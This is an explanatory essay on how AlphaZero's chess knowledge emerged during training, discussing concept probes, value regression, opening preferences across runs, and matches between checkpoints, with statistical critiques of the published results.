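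Both runs also use the same network size, learning-rate schedule, number of simulations per move and rate at which new weights enter self-play. The probes use the same human games and definitions. A second seed can therefore show that a rise near step 32,000 is typical of AlphaZero with these settings, but not that chess itself determines the timing or that a network of another size would reach the same concepts at the same point.

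The same concepts can be readable in both runs even if the runs differ in other ways. In some openings, for example, different runs end up favouring different replies.

### What the human list misses

The plots describe the first half of the network much better than the second. Most of the scores rise over the early blocks and then stay flat or fall, and McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that their concepts probe only the earlier layers. The list of human concepts gives little idea of what blocks 11 to 20 do.

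Matrix factorisation was their attempt to find out. For one position, the activations after a block form a table with 64 rows, one for each square, and 256 columns. The method approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones,

Z ≈ ΩF

F holds 36 patterns of 256 numbers each and is the same for all positions. Ω has 64 rows and 36 columns, and its entries give the strength of each pattern on each square. Neither table may contain negative entries, which suits activations that are never negative. The patterns therefore cannot cancel one another, which tends to make each one easier to interpret. For each of the 20 blocks, the researchers fitted the patterns on 10,000 positions, which gave 720 patterns in total. They then drew Ω on the board for 50 random positions to see where each pattern was strong.

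McGrath and colleagues could interpret some patterns, such as the diagonal moves and the count of enemy pieces that can reach a square. Another seems to mark good moves for the side to move. In one position it was strong on d2, where the opponent had left a queen undefended. The researchers could not interpret most of the patterns in the later blocks. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of patterns, that an activation's place in the table may no longer correspond to a square on the board in those blocks, or that the patterns may be too complex to understand without the earlier ones they build on. They also warn that their interpretations are provisional until someone tests them quantitatively, ideally by changing the position and observing the response.

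In a later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts missing from the list, ones that AlphaZero had learned but people had not. They used AlphaZero's training history as a filter. Five of the six researchers had also worked on the probing study.

They began with two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points of Elo, the rating scale for chess players. They kept only the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions' policy priors preferred different moves, because positions where both prefer the same move don't show what changed late in training. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), put the stronger program's expected score at 0.68 points a game. The standard Elo formula gives about 0.61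 for a 75-point gap, which is still a clear margin at this level of play.

In each of these positions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction v in the activations that separates them. The problem they solved was

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where z⁺ₜ holds the activations t moves into the preferred line, z⁻ₜ those t moves into a rejected one, and T is the length of the line. As in the probes, keeping ‖v‖₁ small limits the solution to few activations. If AlphaZero prefers a line because its rooks become more active at every step, a direction that measures rook activity would satisfy the condition. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way. The concepts that come out describe a sequence of positions, whereas each of Stockfish's scores describes a single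 one.

To decide which layers to search for concepts, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions from each through the network and calculated the rank of the activations, the number of independent directions they span. In the last block before the heads, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. A layer in the policy head showed a similar gap, 6,771 against 6,544. The raw input had a slightly higher rank for the human games, 730 against 728, so the gap was not simply due to AlphaZero's positions being more varied to begin with. The researchers treat rank as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts and searched these two layers. The difference of about 5% in the last block shows that AlphaZero's own games put the network into states that human games don't reach. The researchers used two filters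 to try to determine whether those extra states contain ideas.

The first filter used the checkpoints again. For each candidate concept, the researchers collected positions that exemplify it and looked for the latest checkpoint whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of them. They trained that checkpoint, as a student, to imitate the final network's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty filter then compared how well each remaining concept could be rebuilt from the directions found in AlphaZero's games and from those found in human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

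After 50 passes over a small set of example positions, a student agreed with the final network about as often as a checkpoint with 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of self-play. This range is a rough estimate of how long AlphaZero itself took to learn whatever the examples contain. Its upper end is far longer than the window in which most of the human concepts became readable.

The choice of student weakens the claim that these are specifically late concepts. In the published examples, the student is the checkpoint at step 16,000. If the run followed the earlier study's schedule, that checkpoint comes before the common rise and has not yet mastered mobility or king safety, so it may disagree with the final network because it plays badly in general. Schut and colleagues included a control for this, in which students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved significantly less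 than those trained on the concept's examples. But the students trained on the concept's examples also improved on random positions, so at least some of what they learned was general chess. The filter on late disagreement between the two strong versions is better evidence that the positions are advanced.

Results from the same method also indicate that Stockfish's concepts fit the end of the network poorly. Schut and colleagues tested the method on concepts people had already labelled, looking for directions in the last block before the heads. The directions they found satisfied the required inequalities in 99% of test cases for concepts about which pieces are on the board, but in only 76% for Stockfish's concepts. An arbitrary direction would satisfy them in about half of cases.

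Four leading grandmasters solved more puzzles built on the surviving concepts after studying examples, which suggests that people can learn the concepts at least partly. The concepts are hard to put into words, and Schut and colleagues describe one only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. In an example, most players would continue attacking the black king by capturing a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side. No Stockfish term corresponds to a plan like that, so the probing study could not plot when it emerged. Schut and colleagues dated their concepts by when a checkpoint's moves began to match the final network's. They did not trace the concept directions back through training, and it is still unknown when the concepts first became readable.

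## Which concepts AlphaZero's own evaluation relies on, and from when

McGrath and colleagues ran a second analysis to find out whether AlphaZero's evaluation follows the concepts that probes can detect. This analysis, called value regression, predicts the value head's output from the concept scores alone.

### From piece counts to a predicted value

For each checkpoint, the researchers took the value head's output v on 100,000 positions and fitted the model

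v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept scores for the position, w holds one weight for each concept, and b is a constant. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and compresses large ones, so the result always lies between −1 and 1, as v does. The value head also ends with a weighted sum passed through tanh. The model uses a handful of human concepts in place of the features the network feeds into that sum.

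Suppose c holds only the differences in piece counts between the side to move and its opponent. Let b be 0 and the weights be 0.2 for a pawn, 0.6 for a knight or bishop, 1.0 for a rook and 1.8 for a queen. The ratios are the ones taught to beginners, and the scale is invented. If the side to move is up a rook but down a knight and a pawn, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2, and tanh(0.2) is about 0.20. If a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point, the expected score is 0.60.

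A side that is a queen ahead gets tanh(1.8) = 0.95, and an extra pawn raises this only to 0.96. In a level position, an extra pawn adds 0.20. This makes sense because an extra pawn hardly changes the result of a game that is already nearly won.

The regression works in reverse, estimating the weights from many positions where v is known. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that minimise the average absolute difference between v̂ and v, then tested the fit on 30,000 further positions. They explain in the preprint that they avoided squared differences because using them systematically underestimated the piece weights.

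A likely reason is that squaring the errors gives a lot of influence to the few positions where material is misleading. Suppose the side to move is a rook ahead in five positions. In four of them v is 0.8, but in the fifth that side is about to be checkmated and v is −0.9. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.46. The one with the smallest absolute error is the median, 0.8, which better describes what an extra rook usually brings. However, a weight can only be "underestimated" relative to some right answer. If the researchers judged by the conventional piece values, the later agreement with those values is a little less impressive than it looks.

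### Piece values

The first regression used only the five piece-count differences, for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The researchers left out positions where all five were zero, because there the model predicts tanh(b) whatever the weights are. They then divided each weight by the pawn's to get each piece's value in pawns. These values approach the conventional ones after 128,000 steps.

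Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues had earlier used the same form of model in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). They fitted it to the results of 10,000 games that a trained AlphaZero played against itself at about one second a move. The fitted values were 3.05 pawns for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen, compared with the usual 3, 3, 5 and 9. They warn against treating these values as a gold standard, partly because AlphaZero's games tend to last longer than human ones.

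The same study trained AlphaZero on altered rules. When pawns could move sideways as well as forwards, a knight was worth only 1.8 pawns, a bishop 1.98, a rook 2.99 and a queen 5.92. The conventional values therefore come from the rules of ordinary chess, not from the method, which helps explain how a program that never saw a human game could arrive at them.

The weights in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* were fitted to the results of games between copies of a strong program. McGrath and colleagues fitted theirs to the network's own evaluations, at each checkpoint, of positions from human games. Neither regression shows that the network counts pieces. An extra rook usually wins, so any evaluation that predicts results well on ordinary positions would give roughly these values.

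Learning the queen's value at 128,000 steps is late for something beginners learn in their first lesson, but dividing the queen's weight by the pawn's may account for part of the delay. Early in training all the weights are noisy and close to zero, so their ratios are unstable. If the queen's weight is 0.05 and the pawn's is 0.01, give or take 0.005, the queen could be worth anything from about 3 to 10 pawns. The evaluation may therefore respond to an extra queen well before the ratio settles near 9.

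### Six concepts together

For the second regression, the researchers used six of Stockfish 8's scores: material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and imbalance. They divided each score by its standard deviation across the positions, which came from human games, so that each weight gives the effect of a typical-sized advantage in that concept. If material had a weight of 0.6 and mobility 0.2, a typical lead in material would move the sum inside tanh three times as far as a typical lead in mobility.

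In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues fitted the model for three seeds, with three samples from each, and reported when the 95% confidence interval for each average weight first excluded zero. No interval excluded zero in the untrained network. The weights for material and space differed from zero at 2,000 steps, and those for king safety, threats and mobility only after 8,000. These last three weights grew substantially only from 32,000 steps, when their probe scores also rose. Imbalance received a very small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon fell back to about zero.

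The chess journalist Doggers writes in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that the preprint's curve for the weight of material rises, levels off and then falls, while mobility and king safety become more important. ChessBase's article on the work of McGrath and colleagues describes this as surprisingly human-like, since people also start by counting pieces and learn the subtler points later.

The order could have varied with the seed, so the repeated runs matter. Nenad Tomašev, one of the researchers, told Doggers that the results agree across runs to some extent but that the progression sometimes looks a little different. Three seeds are few, and the three samples from one seed add little evidence about how much runs differ because they come from the same training run.

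Testing six weights at once also produces false positives. If all six were really zero, and each had an independent 5% chance of appearing not to be, at least one would appear nonzero at about 26% of checkpoints. The early result for material is still easy to believe, because its weight goes on to become the largest influence on the evaluation in early training, but the early result for space is less certain.

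### Where the dates disagree

The preprint and the journal version give different dates for several concepts, and each version also contains two accounts of mobility.

| Concept | Preprint (2021) | Journal version (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | In use from 16,000 steps; largely learned between 10,000 and 30,000 | Differs from zero at 2,000; largely learned between 10,000 and 30,000 |
| Space | Low weight, appearing late in training | Differs from zero at 2,000 |
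| King safety and threats | In use from 32,000 | Differ from zero after 8,000; grow substantially from 32,000 |
| Mobility | In use from 32,000; elsewhere, enters between 10,000 and 30,000 | Differs from zero after 8,000 and grows substantially from 32,000; elsewhere, enters between 10,000 and 30,000 |
| Imbalance | Small negative weight, negligible effect | Minimal weight at 32,000, then about zero |

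Most of the disagreement about material is over what counts as a start. ChessBase's article adds another date, reporting a rapid jump in material's importance around 32,000 steps. Suppose material's weight were 0.02 at step 2,000, 0.1 at step 16,000 and 0.5 at step 32,000, with narrow confidence intervals throughout. A statistical test would date its start to step 2,000. Someone reading the curve by eye might choose 16,000, and someone looking for the steepest part would choose a point between 16,000 and 32,000. The published dates could all describe a single curve like this.

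The date from the statistical test also depends on the number of runs. More runs would narrow the interval and might reveal a weight at 1,000 steps that is now too small to detect. If the test is right, the network's evaluation therefore began to follow material by step 2,000 at the latest.

McGrath and colleagues give two differing accounts of when the value head comes to rely on mobility. In their discussion of openings, they write that it takes in mobility progressively between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the same period in which it does most of its learning about material. In their report on the regression, they place the substantial growth in mobility's weight at 32,000 steps and beyond. Both statements can hold only if the weight is detectable but small before 30,000 steps and grows mainly afterwards. The regression account deserves more trust because it includes intervals and treats each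 concept separately, while the passage on openings summarises the same weights more loosely.

The journal version and the preprint clearly conflict only on space, which is among the first concepts in the journal version and among the last in the preprint. Space may have had a tiny weight that was consistent across seeds from the start but became visible much later, or the early result may be a false positive. The preprint gives no confidence intervals that could distinguish these explanations, so space is weak evidence about the order in which AlphaZero learned concepts.

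### Weights on correlated concepts

Material, mobility and the other scores tend to rise and fall together, which affects what their weights mean. The simplest case is an ordinary linear regression with two concepts, each divided by its standard deviation, and a value scaled in the same way. The weights are then

w₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²)

w₂ = (r₂ − ρr₁) / (1 − ρ²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each concept with the value and ρ is the correlation between the concepts. Using tanh and absolute errors changes the numbers but not the main point.

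Suppose that material and mobility have a correlation of ρ = 0.6 with each other, and that early in training material has a correlation of 0.5 with the network's value and mobility one of 0.3. When both concepts are fitted together, material's weight is (0.5 − 0.18)/0.64 = 0.5 and mobility's is (0.3 − 0.3)/0.64 = 0. Mobility's weight is zero because the network tends to give higher values to the side with more mobile pieces only because that side usually has more pieces. The main advantage of fitting the concepts together is that it shows this, which a separate probe for each concept can't do.

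Now suppose that mobility's correlation with the value rises to 0.4 later in training, while material's stays at 0.5. Mobility's weight rises to 0.16 and material's falls to 0.41, a loss of about a fifth, although the network's evaluation correlates with material as strongly as before. The published decline in material's weight could therefore mean that an extra piece came to count for less, for example because the network learned when a sacrifice works. It could also mean only that some of the weight material had carried because it correlates with mobility and king safety shifted to those concepts.

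The same problem complicates the result for imbalance. Stockfish calculates both imbalance and material from the pieces on the board, so imbalance may add little to a model that already includes material. Its small negative weight in the preprint needn't mean that AlphaZero counts a bishop pair as a disadvantage, since correlated inputs often produce a weight with the wrong sign. Imbalance's probe scores fall in the later blocks, which fits the view of McGrath and colleagues that it plays no direct role in the evaluation, though it may still play an indirect one.

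Concepts missing from the regression can also distort its weights. Stockfish 8 has 13 basic scores, including the total, and the regression uses six. It leaves out pawn structure and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop from promoting. If the network learned to value passed pawns at some checkpoint, part of that change would show up in the weights of included concepts that tend to occur alongside them. The regression also gives each concept a single weight for all positions. An exposed king matters much more when the opponent still has a queen, but the king-safety weight averages over positions with and without one, apart from any adjustment already in Stockfish's score.

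The weights also depend on how confident the value head is. If a network doubled the sum inside its tanh in every position, it would rank positions the same way, but every concept's weight would double. Some of the joint growth of mobility, king safety and threats from 32,000 steps may come from greater confidence. But that would raise all the weights in proportion, so it can't explain why material's weight starts to rise earlier than most of the others and later falls while they rise.

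Judging how much the six concepts matter together requires knowing how much of v they predict at each checkpoint. The researchers tested their fits on held-out positions but discuss the weights, not the remaining error. A concept can have a large weight in a model that explains only a small part of the evaluation. This is more likely late in training, when the network has had time to learn ideas outside Stockfish's list.

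### Why the weights give an order

The two methods largely agree on mobility, king safety and threats, since both the probe scores and the weights rise markedly around 32,000 steps. Nearly all the difference between the methods concerns material.

Probes can recover each side's piece total at every checkpoint, so they can't show when AlphaZero's evaluation starts to use it. The value head's output has no reliable relation to material until training creates one, so the regression can show when that use begins.

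The probes for mobility and king safety can also use information about material, which makes the scores for all three more likely to rise together. The regression fits all the concepts to the same output at once, so mobility gets a weight of its own only when it predicts something that material doesn't.

The reported dates put material first, then mobility, king safety and threats together. Kramnik, judging games between checkpoints, also put material before king safety. McGrath and colleagues find it reasonable that AlphaZero would grasp basic piece values before it understood mobility, but the order alone can't establish that it needed the first to learn the second.

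King safety may also arrive late because the value head learns to predict the results of AlphaZero's own games, and early in training both sides are weak. An exposed king is a serious problem only against an opponent who can attack it. If the players at step 8,000 rarely managed to do so, king safety would hardly affect their results, and a weight near zero would be correct.

The method of *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* could test why the value head came to rely on some concepts late. Someone with the self-play games from each stage of training could fit the six concepts to the game results, then compare those weights with the value head's. If king safety already predicted results at step 8,000 while the value head gave it almost no weight, the network would have been slow to learn it. If the two sets of weights rose together, the delay would come from the games, in which king safety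 at first predicted results only weakly.

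## Changes in play, from opening moves to matches between checkpoints

A network can represent mobility and use it to evaluate positions, yet still give most of its probability to poor moves. To see when AlphaZero's knowledge began to affect its play, McGrath and colleagues tracked the policy prior's opening moves through training and played versions of the program from four checkpoints against one another.

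### The first moves

Chess notation numbers the moves and names the square where a piece lands. 1. e4 means that White opens by moving the king's pawn to e4, and 1. d4 means that White opens by moving the queen's pawn to d4. Dots after the number mark a move by Black, so 1...e5 is a reply to White's first move. N stands for a knight and B for a bishop, and a move with no piece letter is a pawn move.

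For roughly the first 25,000 steps, the prior stays close to uniform over White's 20 legal first moves, so weak moves get about the same 5% as 1. e4. The probabilities of 1. e4 and 1. d4 then both rise over about 30,000 steps. For 1. e4, most of the change happens within 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run.

Black's replies to 1. e4 change in the same period. The journal version compares four replies that people have long favoured (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) with the other 16. The four together start with 20% of the prior, as expected if all 20 replies are equally likely, and reach 80% by about step 60,000. At that point the average popular reply has 20% of the prior, 16 times the 1.25% of the average unpopular one.

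Some moves become more likely during training and then less likely. After 1. e4 e5, AlphaZero's prior first shifts towards both 2. Nf3 and 2. d4, but it soon drops 2. d4. Human players also came to prefer 2. Nf3. After 2. d4, if Black takes the pawn and White's queen takes back, Black can bring a knight to c6 and attack the queen, so White has to move it again.

The search rule helps to explain why the prior stays flat for so long. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, a later Google DeepMind study of AlphaZero, write it out. At each position, a simulation follows the move a with the highest

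Q(a) + C · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that move a has led to so far, P(a) is its prior, N counts the visits to the current position, N(a) counts the visits that went on to a, and C controls how much the search explores. If Q is the same for every move, only the other term affects which move the search picks, so the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the prior. The distribution π then looks like the prior, and training toward it leaves the prior almost unchanged. The prior for the first move can start to change only when the value head begins to give different ratings to the positions that follow each first move.

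Counting material gives little direct help in choosing a first move, because no first move wins a piece. Mobility does differ between first moves. If Black passed, White would have 30 legal moves after 1. e4, 28 after 1. d4 and only 21 after 1. h4, which advances a pawn at the edge of the board. Material may still matter indirectly, since the search looks several moves ahead and active positions may win pieces more often.

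Once the search favours a move, the effect compounds, because a higher prior brings more visits and more visits raise the prior. The self-play network changes every 1,000 steps. If each new network raised the odds of 1. e4 against all other moves by 10% (an invented figure), its probability would go from 5% to 12% after 10 changes, 26% after 20 and 50% after 31, or about 31,000 steps. A steady increase in the odds is enough to produce a curve that looks flat and then climbs fast.

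McGrath and colleagues suggest that the openings change when they do because the network has by then learned the concepts it needs to recognise a good opening. They place the learning of material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and of opening knowledge between 25,000 and 60,000. ChessBase, the chess software company whose game archive the researchers used, likewise links the start of opening theory to the jump in the importance of material near step 32,000. These dates would also fit if a better value head improved everything at once, with no concept depending on another. The two periods also overlap by 5,000 steps.

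### Entropy, and the comparison with human history

To compare AlphaZero's narrowing choices with five centuries of human games, the researchers used entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The sum runs over the possible moves, pᵢ is the probability of move i, and H is measured in bits. With 20 equally likely moves, each term is (1/20) × log₂ 20, so H = log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. A player who always made the same move would have an entropy of 0. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy, which is 20 for 4.32 bits.

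The entropy of AlphaZero's prior for the first move starts at 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, it is 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in the preprint's three runs. The average, 2.86 bits, is equivalent to about seven equally likely moves.

Human players' first moves became more varied over time, whereas AlphaZero's became less varied during training. In surviving games from 1400 to 1800, White opened with 1. e4 so often that the entropy of the first move was only 0.33 bits, about the same as if White had played 1. e4 in 94% of games and 1. d4 in the rest. By the end of the twentieth century, top players also regularly opened with 1. d4, 1. c4 and 1. Nf3, and the entropy had risen to 1.87 bits, between the values for three and four equally common moves.

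The contrast is real, but the two records cover different things. The human record starts with people who already played well enough for someone to write down their games. It leaves out beginners' random moves, so it has no counterpart to AlphaZero's first 25,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues give this as a possible reason for the difference. They add that the human record reflects the collective knowledge of many players, whereas a run of AlphaZero contains a single changing strategy.

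The prior also guides the search, partly by encouraging exploration. During self-play, the program adds random noise to the prior at the start of each search and picks its early moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited them. Because of this noise and the speed of the training games, the researchers advise against reading much into the late swing of all three runs towards 1. d4. According to Zahavy and colleagues, AlphaZero is about 1,000 Elo points weaker if it plays straight from its prior, which corresponds to scoring about 0.3% against the full program. The prior is therefore better evidence of which moves the network would look at than of which move the program would choose.

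A perfect player might not narrow its choice of first moves. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, and if many first moves hold the draw, a perfect player has no reason to prefer one of them. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, White scored 54.1% in the training games of ordinary chess, 51.8% at one second a move and 50.8% at one minute, so White's advantage shrinks as play improves. The study also applied the same entropy measure to nine chess variants and found that those with a wider choice of openings tended to produce fewer decisive games. Some of the 2.86 bits of entropy that remain in AlphaZero's prior may reflect how many first moves are about equally good.

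### Runs that choose different openings

Human chess history can't be rerun to see whether it would take the same course, but AlphaZero can be retrained from new random weights. Nenad Tomašev, another of the researchers, told Doggers that this makes the program a "Petri dish" for asking whether chess knowledge has a natural order.

The clearest result comes from the Ruy Lopez, an opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's pawn on e5. Black can challenge the bishop with 3...a6, the traditional main line, or ignore it and attack White's e4 pawn with 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence. For a long time, players thought the Berlin slightly worse. Its standing changed after Kramnik used it successfully in his 2000 world championship match against Kasparov, and many now regard the two moves as equally good. After a million steps, four runs of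 AlphaZero gave these probabilities:

| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two runs ended up preferring the Berlin and two preferred 3...a6, and each gave its choice a prior probability of at least 85%. Given how varied the first moves were, the researchers had half expected each network to split its probability between the two moves, as it might if it rated them equally. Because different runs strongly favored different moves, a high prior is poor evidence that a move is better than its rivals. McGrath and colleagues think the disagreement between runs adds some weight to the human opinion that neither move has a clear advantage.

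Feedback between search and prior probably accounts for the strength of the preferences. If one run happens to play 3...Nf6 a little more often at first, its training data contain more Berlin positions. The network learns to handle them better and the program scores better with them, so the search visits 3...Nf6 even more. Another run could start with a small accidental lead for 3...a6 and end with an equally strong preference for that move. This mechanism is a guess, since the experiment recorded only the outcome.

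Four runs are also too few to estimate precisely how often each outcome occurs. With a two-two split, the 95% confidence interval for the Berlin's true share runs from 7% to 93%. The 2017 version of AlphaZero, a fifth run, adds slight evidence. It had Black in a Ruy Lopez in two of the ten games against Stockfish that Silver and colleagues published, and it played the Berlin (3...Nf6) both times.

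In a run where AlphaZero came to prefer the Berlin, its prior shifted rapidly to 3...Nf6 after about 100,000 steps. This was later than its adoption of 1. e4 but still early in the million-step run, and human players made the same shift far more slowly. The rapid gain in opening knowledge before step 60,000 therefore settled only the broad choices.

The differences between runs in the table also affect the comparison with human history. If all replies other than the three listed count as a single option, the four runs have entropies between 0.47 and 0.78 bits at this point in the opening, with an average of 0.63. Averaging the four priors first gives 49% for 3...Nf6, 45% for 3...a6, and an entropy of 1.30 bits, about twice the average for a single run, because the runs prefer different moves. The human figure of 1.87 bits also comes from a pooled population, whereas the AlphaZero figure of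 2.86 bits is an average over single networks. Pooling the AlphaZero runs could only raise their figure, so the gap between people and AlphaZero at the end of the two histories is, if anything, understated.

Agents trained from different random seeds may differ in more than which moves they prefer. Zahavy and colleagues argue that chess is too large for AlphaZero to find the best possible strategy, so each agent ends up with one of many good strategies, depending on its memory, computing power and training experience. They trained a team of players inside one network, with an extra input identifying the player, and rewarded all but one of them for placing their pieces differently from the others. The players came to favour different moves in common openings, castled on different sides and built different pawn structures. Choosing the right player for each opening made the team 50 Elo points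 stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, an expected score of about 57% against it.

Those players differed because the researchers rewarded them for it. In a side experiment, Zahavy and colleagues found that groups trained from different seeds, including groups of ordinary AlphaZero players, also benefited from their diversity on chess puzzles. Copies of one player would tend to fail on the same puzzles and gain little from working together. Different seeds therefore seem to produce players with somewhat different weaknesses, even though McGrath and colleagues found that probe scores for human concepts develop very similarly in two runs. Networks that learn basic concepts at similar times can still use them quite differently.

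### Matches between checkpoints

McGrath and colleagues also took the versions of AlphaZero from steps 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 of a single run and had each play 100 games against the next. The Elo scale puts such results on a common footing. It links the difference D between two players' ratings to the stronger player's expected score s, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½:

s = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

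Solving for D gives

D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

Equal players score 0.5 per game on average and have an Elo difference of 0. An average score of 0.64 corresponds to a difference of 100 Elo points, and 0.76 to 200.

| Match | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 v 16,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | at least about 600 |
| 64,000 v 32,000 | 79 | 20 | 1 | about 363 |
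| 128,000 v 64,000 | 52 | 20 | 8 | about 215, on the 80 games printed |

The first three columns of results come from the journal version, and the Elo figures are calculated from the formula. A perfect score has no finite Elo difference, so the figure in the top row is a lower limit. If the earlier version had a 3% chance of winning each game, it would lose 100 in a row only about one time in 20. The 97% score this implies for the later version corresponds to a difference of about 600 points.

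The journal version describes 100 games for each pairing, but the 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses in the bottom row total only 80. Any of the three numbers could be a misprint. The Elo difference would be about 263 points if the missing 20 games were all wins for the later version, 164 if they were all draws, and 85 if they were all losses.

Whichever correction is right, each doubling of training brought a smaller gain in strength than the one before. Because each doubling also took twice as many steps, the gain per 1,000 steps fell even faster, from at least 37 points between 16,000 and 32,000 steps to about 11 between 32,000 and 64,000 and at most 4 after that. The largest measured gain, between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, falls in the interval where many probe scores start to rise. The matches don't include one between the 8,000-step and 16,000-step checkpoints, so an earlier doubling could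 have brought an even larger gain. All the matches come from one training run, and the researchers report no repetition with another seed.

### Kramnik's assessments

The match scores measure how much AlphaZero improved, and Kramnik's task was to identify what it had become better at. He studied games from the three pairings before he saw any of the other results, so the probe scores and value weights could not have influenced him. He almost certainly knew which version was stronger, though, since one of them won all 100 of its games.

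In his view, the version from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely. It misjudged complicated positions and lost games through exchanges that left it behind in material. A typical mistake would be to trade a bishop and a knight, worth 6 points in the beginner's count, for a rook, worth 5. The version from step 32,000 judged material well and could exploit such errors.

Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, Kramnik saw the main change in king safety, especially in positions where the two sides have different pieces. The 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks, which led it into lost positions. He also thought the 64,000-step version was somewhat better at everything.

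The two versions in the last match again differed in king safety. The 128,000-step version was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. In some games, the 64,000-step version sacrificed material for an attack, and the later version took it, defended well, and won with the extra material. Kramnik noticed less difference in positional play and endgames.

This order agrees with the value regression, which also puts material before king safety. The agreement lends the order some support because the two methods are so different. The regression fits weights to the network's evaluations of human games, while Kramnik, a former world champion, read AlphaZero's own games. But Kramnik relied on chess players' concepts, much as the probes rely on a list of concepts that engine programmers wrote. If AlphaZero had learned something with no human name between steps 32,000 and 64,000, he might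 well have described it only as a slight general improvement.

"King safety" may also mean slightly different things in the two sources. Stockfish's score adds up attackers and the shelter of the pawns around a king. Kramnik describes the ability to judge whether an attack will work, which takes calculation as well as a sense of danger. A network could evaluate the pawn shelter correctly at step 32,000 and still misjudge whether an attack will work.

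### Tactical and positional openings

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. Tactics are short, forcing sequences, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Positional play concerns lasting advantages, such as a healthier pawn structure or a better square for a knight.

The preprint describes an attempt to measure whether tactical or positional skill develops earlier. The researchers chose ten tactical and ten positional openings, and checkpoints played 1,000 games against each other from each set. According to Doggers, the tactical set included the Najdorf and the King's Indian, sharp defences that often lead to attacks on the king, and the positional set included the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined. If one kind of skill develops earlier, the Elo difference between two checkpoints should depend on the kind of opening.

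In one of these matches, the later checkpoint won 82.3% of the games and drew 13.6%. Its score is 0.823 + 0.136/2 = 0.891, and the difference is

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.891 / 0.109) = 400 × 0.912 ≈ 365

That is almost the same as the 363 points between steps 32,000 and 64,000 in the 100-game match. (The base of the logarithm matters. Silver and colleagues print the Elo formula with the exponential function, base e, where the standard formula has base 10. With base e, the same score would give a difference of about 840 points.)

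The opening had a far smaller effect. The Elo differences for tactical and positional openings were 22 points apart in one comparison and 29 in another, and chance alone could produce gaps of that size. With 82.3% wins, 13.6% draws and 4.1% losses, the average score is 0.891, and a single game's result has a variance of 0.823 + 0.136/4 − 0.891² = 0.063 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Over 1,000 games, the standard error of the average score is 0.25/√1000, or about 0.008, which is about 14 Elo points at this score. Each set of openings has its own error, so the gap between them has a standard error of about √2 × 14 = 20 points, and a gap of 22 is barely more than one standard error. The gap's standard error is smaller in a more even match, about 16 points if the later checkpoint scored 0.82 with 20% draws, but 29 points would still be less than the two standard errors researchers usually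 require.

Even this is too generous, because it treats the 1,000 games as independent. Each set has only ten openings, with an average of 100 games each, and games that start from the same position have a lot in common. Suppose the later checkpoint's advantage varied between openings with a standard deviation of 60 Elo points. Picking a different ten openings would then typically shift a set's average by 60/√10 = 19 points, and the gap between the sets by 27, however many games the checkpoints played. Sorting openings into tactical and positional is also a human judgement, and a game that begins with a tactical opening such as the Najdorf can turn quiet.

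Draws are another problem because they compress the Elo scale, as Silver and colleagues point out. Suppose a player wins four games for every one it loses. If a fifth of all games are drawn, it scores 0.74, a difference of 182 Elo points. If three fifths are drawn, it scores 0.62, a difference of only 85. Quiet openings may well produce more draws, which would make the same difference in skill look smaller in the positional set. Match conditions also affect the draw rate, which rose with thinking time under every set of rules tested in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. A cleaner test would compare how much each checkpoint improves against a fixed opponent, and report wins, draws and losses separately for each opening.

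According to Doggers, the researchers consider the evidence circumstantial and say that the order in which AlphaZero learns these skills needs further study.

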